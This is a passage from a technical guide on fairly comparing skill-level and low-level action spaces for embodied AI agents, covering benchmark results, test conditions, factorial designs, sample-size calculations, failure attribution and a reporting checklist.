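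A detailed log of a home is also a privacy risk, so the designer has to encrypt it, delete what is no longer needed and restrict who can read it. The user should get a short, readable version that lists what the robot did and which permissions it relied on. When two robots come from different manufacturers, the natural choice to keep their logs consistent is whoever runs the software that coordinates them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, though a household robot may not count as high-risk.

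With such a trace, the auditor can explain why the cup broke. The user's answer and the call both refer to `cup_2`, and an image shows the blue cup in the gripper, so the robot had the right cup and permission to move it. The force on the wrist jumps at 14:02:31.6, before the gripper loses the cup, which suggests a collision rather than a weak grasp. The controller's obstacle map dates from 14:01:48 and shows the cupboard closed, but an image that the model received at 14:02:20 shows the door open. The robot therefore had an image of the open door, but nothing passed this information to the controller. The designer can fix this by making the software update the map before every arm movement and block the movement if the map is more than a few seconds old.

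## Comparing action spaces in a fair test

Suppose one version of the kitchen robot brings the right cup in 80% of trials and another in 60%. If the first runs in a simulator that puts the cup in the gripper whenever the model calls `pick(cup_2)`, while the second has to steer its gripper to the handle, the two success rates measure different abilities. Readers can't see this from the rates alone. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) avoids this problem by stating the level of control next to each score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 41.4% success rate on the paper's 35 tasks "with native control".

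### EmbodiedBench and the gap between levels

In EmbodiedBench, the best-known comparison of action levels, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models did well with high-level actions but struggled with low-level ones, especially when manipulating objects. Two of the environments use skills, and two use low-level actions, which are single displacements or rotations. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with and without extra tools for perception, planning and control. The table shows success rates.

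| Environment | Actions | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | Claude 4.6, 2026 | Claude 4.6 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED (household) | Skills | 56.3% | 64.0% | 81% | 92% |
| EB-Habitat (household) | Skills | 59.0% | 68.0% | 67% | 77% |
| EB-Navigation | Steps and turns | 57.7% | 44.7% | 62% | 85% |
| EB-Manipulation | Gripper commands | 28.9% | 25.4% | 37% | 38% |

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the action level, because each environment has different tasks and uses only one action level. GPT-4o did about as well with low-level navigation as with skills, so for that model the gap is between manipulation and the other environments. The step limits also differ, at 30 for the household environments, 20 for navigation and 15 for manipulation.

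The environments also test different abilities. Without images, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.7% to 17.4% in navigation but rose slightly in EB-ALFRED, from 56.3% to 58.0%. When acting through skills, the model could evidently work from the list of actions and the text feedback, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent can find a cup by sight.

Even the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 48%, 48% and 46% in the first three environments, 8 to 12 points below the 2025 results. Differences in the prompt could cause a drop of this size. When Yang and colleagues removed the ten worked examples from their prompt, success on the basic EB-ALFRED tasks fell from 64% to around 40% for GPT-4o and from 72% to around 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

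### The case for low-level actions

In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) object that ready-made commands such as "look at the apple" hide whether a model can aim a camera or find its way. In their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, which has 1,085 test cases, the agent moves in four directions, turns, and tilts its view, choosing every distance and angle itself. Three complex tasks measure overall performance, and four simpler tests measure the underlying skills separately. The table shows results for two of the 15 models. All scores are success rates except the perception score, which combines how many of the model's descriptions were right with how much of the scene they covered.

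| Test | What the agent has to do | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Answer a question about the room | 52.4% | 37.9% |
| Search | Find an object, approach it and centre it in view | 34.6% | 4.6% |
| Interaction | Put an object in or on another | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Perception | List visible objects and where they are | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| Alignment | Centre a nearby object by turning | 64.2% | 39.3% |
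| Navigation | Get within 1 m of a visible object | 63.2% | 53.5% |
| Planning | Carry out a task in several stages | 72.5% | 67.9% |

The two models are close in interaction but far apart in search, and the separate tests help explain why. Claude Opus 4 is much worse at alignment, which search requires. The interaction task adds `PickUp`, `PutIn`, `Open` and `Close`, which probably make precise aim less important. The planning test supplies ready-made navigation, so only part of the benchmark is low-level.

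Multiplying skill scores isn't enough to predict success on a complex task. If search needed only navigation and alignment, and these failed independently, o3 would succeed 41% of the time and Claude Opus 4 21%. Both models did worse, partly because they also had to find the object.

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one form of help at a time to see which ability limited its performance. A `LookAt` action centred any visible object, and another teleported the agent to it. Search improved most with `LookAt`, while exploration and interaction improved with teleporting or a ready-made plan. A perfect description of each image hardly helped. `LookAt` and teleporting are in effect skills that never fail, so these results show the most a designer could gain from adding such a skill.

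All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also used trial runs to remove cases that were too easy, so the low scores partly reflect how they chose the cases.

### The case for high-level actions

*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial reasoning with high-level actions. Its 3,081 tasks require information that the first view doesn't provide, such as whether an object is inside a glass or behind it. The agent can move, turn, pick things up, fill and pour, and it ends the episode with an answer. With low-level control, an agent might fail because its grasp slipped or its position drifted, and the score wouldn't show whether the agent had known where to look. The researchers regard low-level control as important but separate.

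Both choices are reasonable for what they measure. ESI-Bench would detect that a kitchen robot never looks behind the toaster, even if its arm worked perfectly, and NativeEmbodied would detect that a robot knows where the cup is but can't centre it in view. A designer choosing an action space for a real robot needs to know about both problems, so the comparison has to vary the action level while keeping the tasks the same.

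### Conditions to fix or report

Perception can easily differ between action spaces unintentionally, because a skill usually contains an object detector and a pose command doesn't. In EB-Manipulation, removing the boxes drawn around detected objects lowered GPT-4o's success rate on basic tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%. Both versions of the robot should therefore receive the same images and object positions. Otherwise, the test compares detectors as well as action spaces.

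**Controller quality** matters most when simulated skills always work. If six skills each work 90% of the time on the physical robot, all six succeed together only 53% of the time. The designer can measure each skill's failure rate on the robot and make the simulated skill fail at the same rate. The best design still needs a trial on the physical robot. In tests by Bai and colleagues, programs gave Claude Code an advantage in simulation that disappeared on the physical robot.

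The software an agent runs in can change how models rank. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of tests in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26%. In Claude Code, with the same tasks, time limits and reasoning effort, Astra solved 22% and Opus solved 25%. A fair test should also keep reasoning settings the same. When Peng and colleagues had two models reason before each action, planning improved but alignment and navigation got worse, so a setting that suits skills may hurt low-level control.

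**Invalid actions** need a rule that applies to every version. EmbodiedBench lets the agent make a new plan from the current state. Hong and colleagues convert the model's output to the nearest valid action where they can. If the output is still invalid, they prompt the model once more, and a second failure uses up a step. Automatic correction is risky for the kitchen robot, because changing `pick(cup)` to `pick(cup_2)` makes the choice being tested. Technical errors also need a rule. In *Embodied First Exam*, one program ended the session whenever a content filter blocked a reply from Gemini 4 Argon, and only 5% of those attempts passed. Claude Code prompted the model to continue instead, and attempts with a blocked reply passed about as often as others.

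**Time** can stop while the model generates a reply, as in RobotWorld, or continue, as in RUIBench. A pause favours action spaces that need many decisions, because the extra replies take no simulated time.

**Budgets** can favour one design even when they are the same for all. RobotWorld limits calls that don't move the robot, and Yang and colleagues based these limits on GPT-6 Astra's records. In a block-stacking task, Claude Opus 5.5 used more calls to analyse images and ran out of them at simulator step 313, after placing the first block. Astra placed its first block at about the same point but went on to finish the stack at step 635. It's safer to set a generous limit and check that more steps wouldn't help. When Hong and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 50 steps with Gemini 3.1, accuracy rose quickly up to 15 steps, was almost flat after 30 and fell slightly beyond 40. Low-level actions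 would need a higher limit.

**The judge of success** should be independent of the agent. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, check the final state regardless of what the agent declares, and count episodes that end in an unrecovered error as failures. The designer also has to decide whether reaching the goal ends the episode. In EmbodiedBench it does, so an agent can succeed without recognising that it has finished. RobotWorld has conditions that an agent can't meet by briefly passing through the right position. For example, a mug has to rest on the table after the gripper has released it.

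### One cup scored in three ways

In this invented example, the kitchen robot fetches the blue cup once with skills and once with pose commands, and succeeds both times. The simulator runs 20 steps per second. Each skill takes 150 steps because its controller returns the arm to a safe position afterwards, while each pose command takes 40.

| Measure | Six skills | Fourteen pose commands | Lower |
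|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 6 | 14 | Skills |
| Simulator steps | 900 | 560 | Poses |
| Seconds if the world pauses | 45 | 28 | Poses |
| Seconds with 8-second replies | 93 | 140 | Skills |
| Seconds with 1-second replies | 51 | 42 | Poses |

If each reply takes T seconds, the total time is 6T + 45 seconds for skills and 14T + 28 seconds for poses. Skills are therefore faster only if a reply takes more than about 2.1 seconds, so a designer who chose skills with a slow model might choose poses with a faster one.

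Because of these differences, which robot succeeds depends on the type of budget. Only the robot with skills succeeds within a limit of ten decisions, while only the robot with poses succeeds within a limit of 600 simulator steps.

Efficiency measures also conflict in real episodes. To place a cube in RobotWorld, GPT-6 Astra used fewer tool calls than Claude Opus 5.5 (24 against 31) but more simulator steps (286 against 239). In the RoboColiseum test, joint control took more steps than pose control but less time.

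Average step counts also depend on how a study counts failures. Peng and colleagues count each failed episode as one step more than the limit. By this measure, Claude Opus 4 did better than o3 in navigation, with 9.7 steps against 11.1, even though it succeeded less often, because its successful episodes were much shorter. It's clearer to report success separately and compare step counts on the tasks that both designs completed.

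### A test of eight designs

The designer may also want to know whether messages and questions help, and whether their effect depends on the action level. A factorial test covers every combination of skills or poses, messages on or off, and questions on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs.

The designer should test all eight action spaces on the same layouts in a mixed order, so that a change to the model or a worn gripper doesn't affect only one of them. The layouts should include clear and ambiguous requests, and tasks that one robot can do alone as well as tasks that need both. The second robot should still be present when messages are off. When questions are off, the designer should also remove them from the prompt, or the model may waste turns trying to ask.

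Invented success rates could look like this:

| | Neither | Messages only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 50% | 58% | 70% | 80% |
| Poses | 46% | 44% | 62% | 60% |

The four designs with questions average 68% and the four without them average 49.5%, so questions add 18.5 percentage points. By the same method, skills add 11.5 points and messages add 3.5.

The average for messages is misleading, though, because they add 9 points with skills and take away 2 with poses. This may be because a robot using poses has to make many decisions and can't spare turns for talking. The 11-point difference is called an interaction, and a designer who tested messages with only one action level would miss it. Success rates also don't show whether the robot asked unnecessary questions, so the test should record the measures of asking.

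### How many episodes

Small tests can't settle such differences. *ManipScope* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 23% to 88% for three successes in five trials, a success rate of 60%. Repeating a test helps show how much results vary by chance. In *VABench* (2026), models attempted the same 20 layouts of each task three times, and success rates on single tasks had standard deviations of up to about 18 percentage points between runs.

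To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each design needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

episodes. For 50% against 60%, this gives 7.85 · (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

| Ten-point difference to detect | Episodes per design | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two designs, 50% against 60% | 385 | 770 |
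| Two designs, 80% against 90% | 197 | 394 |
| Two designs on the same layouts, 50% against 60% | About 235 | About 470 |
| Average effect of one feature across eight designs | 97 | 776 |
| Interaction between two features across eight designs | 385 | 3,080 |

The third row assumes that the designs have different outcomes on 30% of layouts, with one doing better on 20% and the other on 10%. Testing both designs on the same layouts requires fewer episodes because differences in layout difficulty affect both equally.

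The eight-design test estimates the three average effects efficiently because every episode counts towards each of them. At five minutes per episode, 776 episodes take about 65 hours. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many episodes, so the 11-point difference in the example could easily be due to chance in a test of that size. With seven possible effects and interactions, there is about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The designer should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter.

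By the same formula, RUIBench's 150 episodes per interface are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 16 points. In RobotWorld, GPT-6 Astra solved 16 of 84 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13, with one attempt per task. Eight tasks were solved only by Astra and five only by Opus. If the two models had been equally likely to be the sole solver of each of these 13 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

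### Assigning failures to the model, controller or interface

The designer has to find out why episodes failed before deciding what to fix. Yang and colleagues classified 110 of GPT-4o's failures as errors of perception, reasoning or planning. Planning errors made up 55% of the failures in EB-ALFRED and 44% in EB-Manipulation, while perception errors made up 4% in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. These categories all describe the model, so none covers failures caused by a weak controller or a missing action.

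A better method is to restart a failed episode from a saved state and change one thing:

| What went wrong | What to change | Cause if this fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| `pick(cup_2)` was the right call, but the gripper closed on air | Use a controller that always succeeds | Controller |
| The user said "blue", but the model chose the white cup | Let a person choose, with the same images and actions | Model |
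| The cup was under a shelf and every grasp came from above | Add a sideways grasp | Interface |
| An image showed an open door, but the controller's map didn't | Pass the information to the controller | Interface |

The designer should also restart each episode several times without changing anything, because some will succeed by luck. Some failures have two causes. For example, a model may choose the wrong cup when the controller would have dropped the right one, so correcting only the choice or only the controller would not be enough. These failures need their own category, as do failures that nobody can explain.

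ESI-Bench makes such substitutions across a whole benchmark. It compares an active test, in which the agent chooses its own views, with a version in which the agent receives the images from a known good route. People also took the active test, using the same actions as the models.

| Question | GPT-5, own views | GPT-5, good views | People, own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two objects touch? | 64.2% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
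| What kind of triangle do three objects form? | 26.0% | 26.0% | 74.3% |

On the first question, GPT-5 mainly struggled to choose where to look. On the second, good views didn't help, so it had trouble interpreting what it saw. People did well on both, so the interface is unlikely to have caused either problem.

### Reporting checklist

A report on an action space should state:

- **Tasks:** the instructions, the number of layouts and how the designer selected them.
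- **Actions:** every action with its arguments, and how much runs before the model looks again.
- **Controller:** the success rate of each skill, and whether simulated skills can fail.
- **Perception:** the images, object positions and other information that the model receives.
- **Model and software:** versions, prompt, worked examples and reasoning setting.
- **Errors:** what happens after an invalid action or a technical fault, and whether it uses up budget.
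- **Time and budget:** whether the world pauses, how long replies take, every limit, and how many episodes reached one.
- **Judge:** who or what decides success, whether success ends the episode, and how many completion claims were false.
- **Results:** the number of episodes, success with its uncertainty, decisions, simulator steps, seconds and cost.
- **Failures:** how many came from the model, the controller, the interface, a combination or an unknown cause.
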